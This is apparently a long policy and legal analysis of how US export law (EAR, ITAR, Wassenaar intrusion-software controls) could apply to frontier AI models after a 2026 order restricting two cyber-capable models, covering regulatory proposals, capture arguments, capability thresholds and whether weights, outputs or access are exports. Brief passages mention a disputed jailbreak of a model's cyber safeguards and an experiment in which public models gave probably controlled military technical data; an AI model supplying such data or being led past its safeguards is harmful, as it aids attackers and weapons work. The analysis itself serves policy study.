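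In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator without a veto amounts to a well-funded government test team with a disclosure rule. The developer could still be sued after a disaster, but liability would not undo it. She particularly criticizes the deadline because the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She accepts one reason for the design, that it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public.

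OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and only for the specific functions Congress took over.

### Voluntary testing

Both companies were already letting the government test their models under agreements. Graham (2025), who testified for Anthropic in December 2025, reported on his disclosure form that the company had a voluntary memorandum with CAISI for testing before release, with no payment involved, and a similar arrangement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

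By late June 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to voluntary review. Meta was the last large developer outside the system, and the administration was pressing it to join. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4* relays this from New York Times reporting, along with a Meta spokesperson's comment that the company hoped to sign soon. Zvi doubts that a review backed by that much pressure can be called voluntary.

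OpenAI's experience that month partly supports his view. When the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, Lehane (2026) gave OpenAI's official view in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, complaining of an "undefined federal process" and asking for consistent, repeatable tests with set timelines.

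Altman sounded more positive in September, when he called the voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". By then the administration had a framework under which officials might get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale. OpenAI was therefore warning about its product much as Anthropic had in April, but it still preferred voluntary review.

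### Chips, weights and distillation

Hardware is the only thing that leading developers have plainly asked the government to put under export control. In 2025 Amodei criticized the Trump administration's handling of chip exports and urged stricter controls on sales to China, as Fortune (2025) reported. His June essay calls for expanding controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and for coordinating those controls with other democracies. OpenAI's June blueprint likewise asks policymakers to strengthen export controls and close loopholes. But in early 2025 Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud computing around the world, argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would burden American providers.

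OpenAI and Anthropic want governments to require developers to secure their model weights. OpenAI asks for mandatory protection of "unreleased" weights against hackers and insiders, which leaves companies free to publish a model's weights. Anthropic's proposal covers the whole development environment, including training systems and the access developers give to trusted partners. It would also require regular attempts to break into the developer's own systems, with the categories of findings reported to the government. Both requests concern theft, and neither would limit which customers may use a model on the developer's servers or set rules based on a customer's nationality.

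Anthropic's requests on distillation are mostly about information. It wants channels through which developers can report copying attempts to the government and to each other, and legal protection for companies that share their defenses. It also proposes a government intelligence unit to track who is misusing or distilling models with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic did not ask for a license requirement on foreign users, which would target distillation more directly by closing the accounts that copiers use.

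Altman came closer than anyone at Anthropic to proposing that a country's access to American models should depend on its conduct. After a meeting of AI company chiefs at the G7 summit, he wrote in the Financial Times in favor of a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Lehane, who quotes the proposal, does not call it export control, but a country outside the forum could presumably lose access, which is much the same result.

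The last row of this table shows, for comparison, what a cyberweapon classification under export law would involve.

| Measure | What it would control | Who would decide | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block a release | Release to anyone, at home or abroad | An agency relying on outside evaluators, subject to the courts | A finding of catastrophic risk, or a missing or poor evaluation |
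| Mandatory testing without a veto | Timing of the release and what the developer must publish | The developer, after CAISI reports | A planned release of one of the most capable models |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, as a matter of law | The developer | An agreement with the government |
| Chip export controls | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | BIS | The chip's specifications, its destination and its buyer |
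| Weight security | The developer's own systems and staff access | The developer, answerable to an agency | Development of a covered model |
| Distillation reporting | Information about copying attempts | The developer, which reports to an agency | Detection of an attempt |
| Cyberweapon classification | Transfers abroad or to foreign persons | BIS, or the State Department for military items | A match with a list entry, or a letter to one company |

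Apart from the chip controls, none of the developers' requests depends on a user's residence or citizenship. A power to block a dangerous model would be broader than a cyberweapon classification in one respect, because it would keep the model from Americans too. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the June order would not have affected an American criminal with a Fable 5 account.

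### Regulatory capture and fear as marketing

In October 2025, long before the June order, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by helping to write it.

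The charge could be true even if no one at Anthropic is lying. Outside evaluations, risk reports every six months and repeated security tests cost a company with billions in revenue very little, but a newcomer would have to take on all of them as soon as it reached the frontier. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, whose audit and testing rules she thinks could work as a "tollbooth". Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and action on distillation protects existing models from cheap imitation. Restricted release lets the developer pick which companies get the best security tool first. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, while the weaknesses that make cyberattacks so dangerous go unrepaired.

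The established companies also know the most about testing frontier models, so a regulator will need their help to design the tests. Khan considers this a longer-lasting source of influence than the statute. A neutral law can still favor the industry if the industry supplies the benchmarks that define what counts as dangerous.

One version of the charge is that alarming claims about a model are marketing, because a frightening model is also an impressive one. Small (2026) reported critics making this argument within days of the Mythos announcement. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram explains that such claims are supposed to encourage companies to buy the product and persuade governments to give its maker a say in the rules. A bank told that Mythos can find flaws in every major operating system has an obvious reason to want it. Anthropic also had investors to impress, since it filed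 confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 1, nine days before Amodei's essay appeared.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's October accusation "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the administration on many issues and engaged in policy debates "in a substantive, fact-forward way", according to The Decoder. In his essay, Amodei responds to the marketing charge by rejecting the idea that AI has a public-relations problem. He writes that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. The framework also addresses the worry about startups, because its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt almost all of them.

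The companies' conduct gives some support to both sides. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview and annoyed paying customers with strict safeguards on Fable 5, though a company might also do this to build a reputation for caution. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of lobbying to kill or weaken useful rules. Amodei acknowledges mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers. He feared that rules written too early would add paperwork and miss the real dangers.

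Regulatory capture explains some of the requests much better than others. It fits OpenAI's blueprint fairly well, since OpenAI asks for an evaluator that can't block a release, a deadline that favors the developer and an end to overlapping state laws. It also fits the support for chip controls, although people with no commercial interest in them have long supported them too. It doesn't explain well why Anthropic asked the government for a power to ban Anthropic's own products. That idea also had support outside the industry. In April, well before Amodei's essay, Just Security argued that regulators should be able to test a model before release and pause it if the risks were unacceptable.

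In August Sacks made a different accusation against Amodei, that he wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that issue American driver's licenses and are known for long lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The DMV comparison is a fairer description of Amodei's proposal than the one Sacks gave in June, because the DMV does not regulate weapons and Amodei asked for roughly that kind of licensing office, one for a useful but risky product.

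### Whether a warning amounts to consent

One could still argue that Anthropic has no right to complain, because it said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, asked for regulation, and got what it wanted when the government believed it.

This is partly right. Anthropic sold Fable 5 as a safe version of a dangerous model, so it has to take a reported hole in the safeguards seriously. It also can't dismiss the government's underlying worry as ignorant, because it raised the same worry itself. That is a good argument for asking Anthropic to fix the hole quickly or to withdraw the model until it had.

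Developers' warnings and requests for regulation are not enough to justify classifying their models as cyberweapons. Many manufacturers warn about the dangers of their products without being regulated as arms makers. When a drug company restricts a medicine to hospitals because an overdose can kill, the authorities don't require an export license for every foreign patient. Asking for one kind of regulation also doesn't imply agreement to any other kind. Anthropic's request included outside testing, fixed criteria and a right to go to court, so it was not an agreement to regulation without those conditions.

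Anthropic's description of Mythos also has limited weight in export law, because an item's place on the control list depends on what it is and does. BIS could reasonably start from the company's statements as useful evidence of what the model can do, but it would still have to show that the model fits a control or that a particular export poses an unacceptable risk.

Treating warnings as consent would also be bad for safety. Officials learned about Mythos Preview's offensive abilities because Anthropic briefed them before anyone outside the company had access. If governments could later treat a candid briefing as an admission that the developer makes weapons, the next developer's lawyers would advise it to say less. This would do the most harm to voluntary testing, which depends on companies bringing their most worrying results to the government.

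## What classifying a model as a cyberweapon would mean

Neither the EAR nor the ITAR has a control category called "cyberweapon". In covering the June order, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had classified the two models as cyber weapons, and SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) likened the order to controls on weapons systems and nuclear technology. But an is-informed letter puts a license requirement on a named item without changing its classification, and weapons fall under the State Department's jurisdiction. According to HEAL Security, the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited comes from ECRA's section on interim controls.

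To classify a model as something like a cyberweapon, officials would have to fit it into an existing export control entry or write a new one. The nearest entries are the EAR's controls on tools for intrusion software and a few paragraphs on the Munitions List.

### The controls on intrusion software

The Commerce Control List has three main entries on the subject, which BIS added through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021):

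- ECCN 4A005 covers equipment that someone specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software, deliver it, or exercise command and control over it.
- ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.
- ECCN 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software.

"Command and control" means directing a program that an attacker has already planted on someone else's machine.

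Intrusion software itself is not on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the Wassenaar members left exploits out, so an unpublished exploit is normally classified as EAR99. A security company can usually send one to a foreign software maker without a license, but it has to check the rules before it exports instructions for writing an exploit or the program that delivers it.

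The definition also leaves out many simple attacks, because it covers only software that evades monitoring or defeats "protective countermeasures", a term that Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* quotes from the regulation. One such countermeasure shuffles the layout of memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. The earlier exploit for the unchecked user name would count only if it got past a defense like this. BIS also excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to take programs apart.

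The wording of 4D004 was unchanged in June 2026, according to a copy on the *ECCN 4D004* page of the data site Base. Base also shows that BIS has meanwhile added a paragraph to 4A005 for equipment that also reaches the performance limits for advanced AI chips.

### How the controls came about

The Wassenaar members adopted the controls in 2013 to address spyware. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* traces the proposal to non-governmental organizations, which had warned that repressive governments were eavesdropping on dissidents and reporters. The original text covered items for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software.

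Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* points out that the United States normally writes new Wassenaar controls into its own rules within a few months. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took until May 2015 to publish even a draft, which proposed a license requirement for every destination except Canada (BIS, 2015).

Almost 300 comments came in. Commenters objected that the entries were too broad, described the technology badly, and would require honest companies to get far too many licenses. They also feared that the control on technology for developing intrusion software would cripple security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation can amount to instructions for writing intrusion software. Under the 2015 text, she might have needed a license to warn the company.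 An American firm with a security engineer in India might also have needed a license whenever the team discussed an attack.

BIS dropped the draft, and US negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the members published a revised text with three changes:

- "Command and control" replaced the vaguer words "operation" and "communication".
- Technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response became exempt.
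- Programs that only install updates with the owner's permission became exempt. They too deliver code to other people's machines.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response means sharing information about an attack that has already happened with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. According to BIS, eligible recipients include software developers, company security teams and the organizers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. A foreign colleague who is merely interested in attack techniques is not eligible, though the exchange may still fall outside the controls if it is research that the parties intend to publish.

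The US rule came out in October 2021, eight years after the Wassenaar decision. It took effect in March 2022, according to Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*. With it BIS created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which covers most customers abroad. The current text is in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. An exporter cannot use ACE to supply:

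- anyone in the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea
- government users in a long list of countries that includes China, with narrow exceptions for places such as Israel and Taiwan
- private buyers in China and some other countries, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of US companies, or need the tool for disclosure or incident response
- any buyer at all, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission

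BIS expected only about 50 shipments a year under the new entries to need a license. It had no shipping data for those entries, so it extrapolated from overall US exports of telecom and computer services. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and predicts that few exporters would get much use out of it. Both could be right, because a company may have to work through all of these conditions just to learn that it needs no license.

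### What the Munitions List could reach

The Munitions List has no category for cyber tools either. But BIS warned in its FAQs that a military offensive exploit may fall under Category XI, military electronics, in which case the ITAR take precedence over the EAR. An exploit that a security firm writes for a client's test could therefore be EAR99, while a similar one that a contractor writes for an intelligence agency could be a defense article.

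In the July 2026 text of the eCFR, these are the entries that could plausibly reach an offensive cyber tool:

- Category XI(b): electronic systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collect or exploit information from the electromagnetic spectrum, whatever medium carries the signal.
- Category XI(a)(4)(iii): electronic-warfare systems that hinder the operation of an adversary's electronics. The official examples are jammers and similar equipment, but the wording is broader.
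- Category XI(a)(7): electronic systems under development with Defense Department money, unless the contract says they are for both civil and military use.
- Category XIII(b)(3): military or intelligence code-breaking systems and software.
- Category XVII: anything the government has classified as secret that no other entry covers.
- Category XXI: any unlisted article that the State Department chooses to add until it amends the proper category.

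Category XXI gives officials the most discretion because the State Department's director of defense trade controls policy can use it without waiting for a new entry. The ITAR's general policy is to list articles that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage, and an official who took the most alarming descriptions of Mythos at face value could argue that it provides one.

Category XI(b), like 4A005 and 4D004, depends on the term "specially designed". The ITAR definition, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, is nearly the same as the one in the EAR. An item meets the definition if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. BIS gives the example of a garage-door opener, which sends a coded signal that someone could use to set off a bomb. The opener is not specially designed to set off explosives because it lacks the range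 and advanced coding of equipment made for that purpose.

Software that meets this test can still be excluded under one of several exceptions. One covers general-purpose software, which the developer wrote with no particular kind of equipment in mind. Another covers software meant for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items. Under the ITAR, a company that relies on either exception needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts, to prove that the software qualifies.

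A company that is unsure whether the Munitions List covers its product can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Under the 2019 rules, as reproduced by LegalFix, the request includes the history of the product's design, and State decides in consultation with Defense, Commerce and other agencies. The determination only establishes which department licenses the product. It is not permission to export, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* stresses.

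A company that disagrees with the State Department's decision can ask a deputy assistant secretary in the same department to reconsider and then appeal to the assistant secretary, according to FindLaw's *Commodity jurisdiction*. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, bars courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the list, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Taking an item off the list also requires 30 days' notice to Congress, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*.

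### Three products put through the tests

Suppose a company sells three products. The first is a general-purpose hosted model that answers questions, writes code and can write an exploit. The second is a model tuned for offensive security, sold to penetration testers, who attack companies' systems at their request. The third is an agent, a program that directs the model, sends exploits to a target and then controls the machines it breaks into.

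The general model may not be software at all under the EAR, which define software as a collection of programs and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 in 2025. If officials nevertheless counted the running service as software, it would arguably generate intrusion software every time it wrote an exploit that defeats a computer's protections. But 4D004 covers only software specially designed or modified for this purpose, and the company did not design or modify the model for it. The model's ability to write exploits comes largely from its ability to write and repair ordinary code.

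An official could reply that the garage-door opener is not controlled partly because it is too weak to do a detonator's job, while a frontier model may be as good at writing exploits as any tool made for the purpose. This is a reasonable reading of "peculiarly responsible", and it would be stronger if the company had trained the model on exploit-writing tasks. The company could still rely on the exception for general-purpose software, and it has the better argument, though an official could contest it.

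The general model also falls outside Category XI(b), because the company did not design it for intelligence work. The State Department would probably have to use Category XXI to put it on the Munitions List.

The tuned model comes much closer to falling under 4D004, which also covers software "modified" to generate intrusion software. Further training on exploit writing is a modification in the ordinary sense, and the company's training records and advertising would show the purpose of that training. It is still unclear whether a model counts as software. A version trained only to find and repair flaws would probably stay outside 4D004, since BIS does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability.

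Whether the Munitions List covers the tuned model depends partly on its customers. XI(b) does not cover a product developed for commercial testers, but it might cover one that an intelligence agency commissioned. If the Defense Department paid for the development, XI(a)(7) could also apply.

Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, is hard to classify. Removing a filter changes what customers can get from the service but does not teach the model anything about attacks, so the phrase "modified for the generation of intrusion software" fits it poorly.

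The agent is the clearest case. It is plainly software, and the company wrote it to send exploits to targets, which is delivery, and to run the machines afterward, which is command and control. It would meet the terms of 4D004 even if the exploits it carried were EAR99 and no entry covered the model directing it.

If the agent encrypts its traffic, as many commercial testing tools do, BIS would classify it as encryption software under ECCN 5D002, which has its own license exception. Soliman and colleagues explain that BIS added a bar on unauthorized attacks to that exception in 2022 to match the one in ACE. Like the tuned model, the agent could also fall under Category XI(b) if the company built it for an intelligence agency.

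The existing entries therefore control the agent, which competitors could write for themselves, more effectively than the general model, which supplies most of the agent's skill.

### "Weapon" in the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict has its own concept of a weapon, though no treaty defines the word. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of legal experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts a cyber tool as a weapon if it is used, designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

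A general-purpose model fits this definition poorly. Its developer does not design it to cause injury or damage, and few of its users want it to. A soldier who used it to wreck a power station's controls might make it a weapon on that occasion, but the same reasoning would make a laptop a weapon. Even the agent would probably not qualify if it only copied files, because espionage alone does not injure anyone or destroy anything. These rules bind armed forces and do not determine who needs an export license.

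### What each outcome would change

The table compares the effects of leaving a product as EAR99, listing it under 4D004, and putting it on the Munitions List, assuming the transfer counts as an export.

| | Uncontrolled (EAR99) | Controlled under the EAR (4D004) | Controlled under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff in the US | Usually no license | No license under ACE, except for nationals of embargoed countries and people acting for certain governments | A license for each foreign person, with past citizenships counted |
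| Allied customers | No license | No license for most of them | A license, with some exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia |
| China | No license, unless the particular buyer or use triggers one | A license, except for banks, insurers, medical institutions, US subsidiaries and work on fixing flaws | Refusal as a matter of policy |
| Publication | Allowed | Allowed, and generally ends the EAR's control | Restricted |

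A listing under 4D004 would have restricted the models much less than the June letter did. A user in Canada would have needed no license, and Anthropic's French or Indian engineers could have kept working with the models. Even a bank in Shanghai could have used them to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems. If Anthropic did ask for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and had these entries in mind, it was asking for far lighter controls than the letter imposed.

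The condition about unauthorized attacks could change that. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people can be sure that some of them will try to break into other people's computers, and under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. It is unclear whether knowing this about customers in general counts as knowing it about any one of them. If BIS thought it did, ACE would be useless for a mass-market model, and every foreign customer outside Canada would need a license.

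A 4D004 listing would also affect the company's internal work. Software specially designed to develop the listed product would fall under ECCN 4D001.a, and the related know-how under 4E001.a. ACE covers both for most foreign staff, but the company would have to identify those it doesn't cover. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* suggests that AI labs adopt the technology control plans that universities and defense contractors use, with staff screening, access limits and logs of how employees use internal models.

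Control under the ITAR would be more burdensome. The ITAR count past citizenships, so releasing the model to a Canadian engineer who used to be a Chinese citizen would be an export to China, which the State Department's policy is to refuse. The company would have to register with the department as a manufacturer of defense articles. The ITAR also have no equivalent of the EAR's 25% threshold for US content, so if a British firm built the model into its own product, the whole product could come under American control.

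The ITAR also cover services, such as when an American company helps a foreign customer use a defense article. BIS takes the opposite position on services under the EAR. It states in its FAQs that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States for an overseas client is not an export.

The EAR and the ITAR also treat publication differently. Published software and technology generally fall outside the EAR, and posting them on a website open to everyone counts as publication. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower because it depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, according to Just Security. The State Department once kept encryption software on the Munitions List, and people who wanted to publish it had to challenge the restriction in court.

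### Setting a capability threshold

Because it is hard to say what a general model was designed for, regulators might prefer to control models by what they can do. The Commerce Control List already does this for many products. BIS gives the hypothetical example of a product that needs a license only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. The equivalent for a model would be a score on a standard hacking test. The rule would have to specify the model's tools and budget, the number of attempts, the passing score, whether safeguards are on, and who runs the test.

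A rule could cover any model that can take over a hardened company network without human help. Testers could check for this on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. If they planted no way in, a model could pass only by doing original security research.

Regulators could also use a developer's own capability scale to check a government tester's findings. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. If the government tester and the developer reached the same conclusion about a model using different methods, regulators would have about as good a basis for a threshold as they could expect.

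Even then, the result would depend on the test conditions. A company with an alert security team is harder to attack than an undefended simulated network, though an attacker can fail many times and keep trying if each attempt takes few resources.

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures the full ability of the underlying model, not of the product that customers use. A threshold based on such tests would classify Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way. Testing with safeguards on would distinguish them, but the classification would then depend on how easily someone could jailbreak the product, which Anthropic and the administration could not agree on in June.

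A fixed line would also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A regulator who had drawn the line there would at first have covered only that model. Once other developers caught up, the regulator would have had to license many more models or move the line. Wassenaar's members took four years to correct the wording of the intrusion-software controls, and the United States took another four to adopt them.

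A model's score also depends on the tools and budget it is given, so someone could raise it above the threshold after the developer had lawfully exported the model. In BIS's 400-megahertz example, the control on know-how covers only the production techniques that get the product past the limit. Nobody can identify the equivalent part of a model's training, because its hacking ability is bound up with its general programming skill.

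If a "Critical" rating triggered an export license requirement, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly or define the level more narrowly. An independent evaluator would reduce the problem but would still need the developer's help to get the best performance out of the model.

Defenders would also look for a model with a high score, so officials can use a threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which customers should have them.

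## What is controlled: weights, outputs or access

Lutnick's letter required a license for exporting two models, but a company that hosts a model can give a foreign customer three things. It can copy the weights to a computer abroad, send the model's answers, or let the customer use the model while it stays on an American server. Anthropic sells the last of these. For each, the legal questions are whether it is an item that the EAR cover and whether providing it is an export.

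### Technology, release and export

In the EAR, technology means information needed for purposes such as developing, operating or repairing an item. It can take any form, and BIS's list of forms includes "models", but the word appears alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulae, so it doesn't settle whether an AI model is technology. That depends on whether somebody needs the information for one of those purposes.

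The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" mainly as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. The deemed-export rule adds "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, and a release must reveal that technology or source code.

### Weights and ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added ECCN 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any model trained on more than 10²⁶ computational operations, unless the developer had published them.

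BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities. Developers fix the amount before training starts, and for a given design, more computation generally produces a better model. BIS did not control smaller models because their weights were already on computers worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models.

An exporter needed a license for every destination, including allies, and BIS planned to review applications with a presumption of denial. It reasoned that anyone can copy weights with basic equipment, and that a terrorist group with a single copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Under a license exception, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Canada, France, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license almost anywhere if they met set security standards. The exception did not apply in Macau or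 in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

BIS also controlled weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, in effect treating the weights as a product of the foreign data center.

Entry 4E091 controlled where model weights went, and nobody needed a license under it to send prompts to a model. BIS wanted the most advanced weights to be stored outside the United States only under strict security. It expected American developers to keep some copies abroad so that they could serve "validated foreign customers" well.

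The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the new Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, but did not formally remove it until *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, though some commentary on the June order says the rule had already been rescinded. Rozenshtein wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, and the Harvard Law Review treats the May 2025 announcement as the rescission itself. Lutnick relied on other powers, and using the entry would have meant enforcing a rule his own department had disowned.

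4E091 classified the weights of the largest models as technology, which is what the E stands for. Now that it is gone, their status is less clear. Weights fit the definition of technology reasonably well. BIS described an AI model as a software program in the Diffusion Rule, and that program can't give useful answers without its trained weights, so the weights are information necessary for its operation. But a developer could argue that they are part of the program and, like object code, mean nothing to a human reader. If that is right, the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to them, because it covers only technology and source code. Rozenshtein thinks weights are technology, and the Harvard Law Review thinks they "probably" are.

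Model weights are an item, and sending them abroad is an export. They currently have no entry of their own on the control list, so the weights of a general-purpose model are probably EAR99, which means a developer can send them to most countries without a license unless an end-use rule or a letter from BIS requires one.

### When an answer is technology

Most model outputs are not items under the EAR. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016) added a note that information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR. A cover letter, for example, falls outside that definition because it is not needed to develop or repair anything.

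Suppose a user abroad asks how to make the heat sensor for a 6A003 thermal camera, and the model replies with a workable process that nobody has published. The definition of "technology" doesn't depend on who wrote the information. Just Security's article on model outputs argues that the definition therefore covers the model's reply as it would cover an engineer's email. It argues the same for "technical data" under the ITAR.

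The article reports an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of the Munitions List, without trying to jailbreak them. An expert who used to analyze Munitions List questions for the State Department helped. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute has not said which categories it tested, and it did not build anything to check whether the information was correct. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that models can produce the kind of information that is controlled, but weak evidence that this information would help someone make a weapon.

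Rozenshtein applies the same idea to the June order. Equipment and software for cyberattacks can be controlled items, so an answer needed to develop or use them is arguably technology. Such an answer leaves the country when the server sends it to a user abroad, and a foreign user in the United States sees it on the screen. This avoids the hardest problem with treating access as an export, because the user has clearly received something.

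### Who exports an answer

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. A user in China who prompts the model is the recipient, so that user cannot be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that runs the model and gives the user access, at least where the same company also developed it. That company decides whom to serve and what the model will refuse. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user had jailbroken the model.

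An official letter about cloud computing supports the opposite view. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a customer who produces data on rented computers gets the main benefit from sending it abroad, so the provider is not normally the exporter. But the provider in that case did not see what its customers were running, and the customers supplied the data and chose the programs. The developer of a hosted model supplies the program that composes the answer, and can monitor the exchange and block it. Just Security has the better argument for such a developer.

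The result is less clear when the user reaches the model through another firm. If an American sales platform sends its French customer's question to a model and returns the answer, the platform also controls what leaves the country.

Complying would be very difficult, whoever the exporter is. Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result also depends on who receives it. According to Just Security, the same transfer may need no license for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. The article argues that developers can't make these decisions reliably in real time, and that blocking every doubtful topic would make the models far less useful. It recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies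 and adjust its expectations accordingly.

### Why controlled answers don't justify a ban on access

The outputs theory explains why a developer might need a license to give particular answers to particular people. Similarly, a camera company needs a license before its engineers reveal controlled designs to foreign customers, but not before they discuss delivery dates. The theory doesn't justify an order as broad as the one in June, which covered every use of two models by every foreign person.

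The Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or naming any controlled item that the outputs might help someone develop. It further objects that the dangerous answers did not yet exist when he signed the letter. In 2016 BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

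Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend a complete ban only as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep controlled answers from getting out. That argument depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. The jailbreak would also have to yield information that requires a license, but BIS leaves exploits themselves off the control list, and its exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers much of what else a model can tell someone about a flaw.

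### Using a hosted model

The government's remaining option is to treat the use of the model as the export. BIS's own guidance is the main obstacle.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS told a company that rented out computing power over the internet that providing computational capacity is a service and not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The company did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. However, sending them controlled software or unpublished instructions for using the system would be an export.

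The 2016 BIS rule also confirmed that one restriction still applies even when nothing is exported. An American company needs a license for any service that it knows will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. A developer that learns a customer is using its model to design a biological weapon therefore can't avoid this requirement by arguing that access is only a service.

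In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licenses for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The opinion is less useful to an AI developer, because those administrators were looking after customers' data, whereas an AI developer's foreign engineers work on the developer's own technology.

The third opinion is the closest to a hosted model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns an online store where customers use a program, with all its features, on the provider's server and never download it. BIS replied that this involves no export of software, even when foreign governments use certain encryption programs that they would need a license to receive as a copy.

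BIS added the qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context." This allows for the outputs theory, since a program might reveal controlled technology to its user while it runs. The qualification does not make using the program an export of the program itself.

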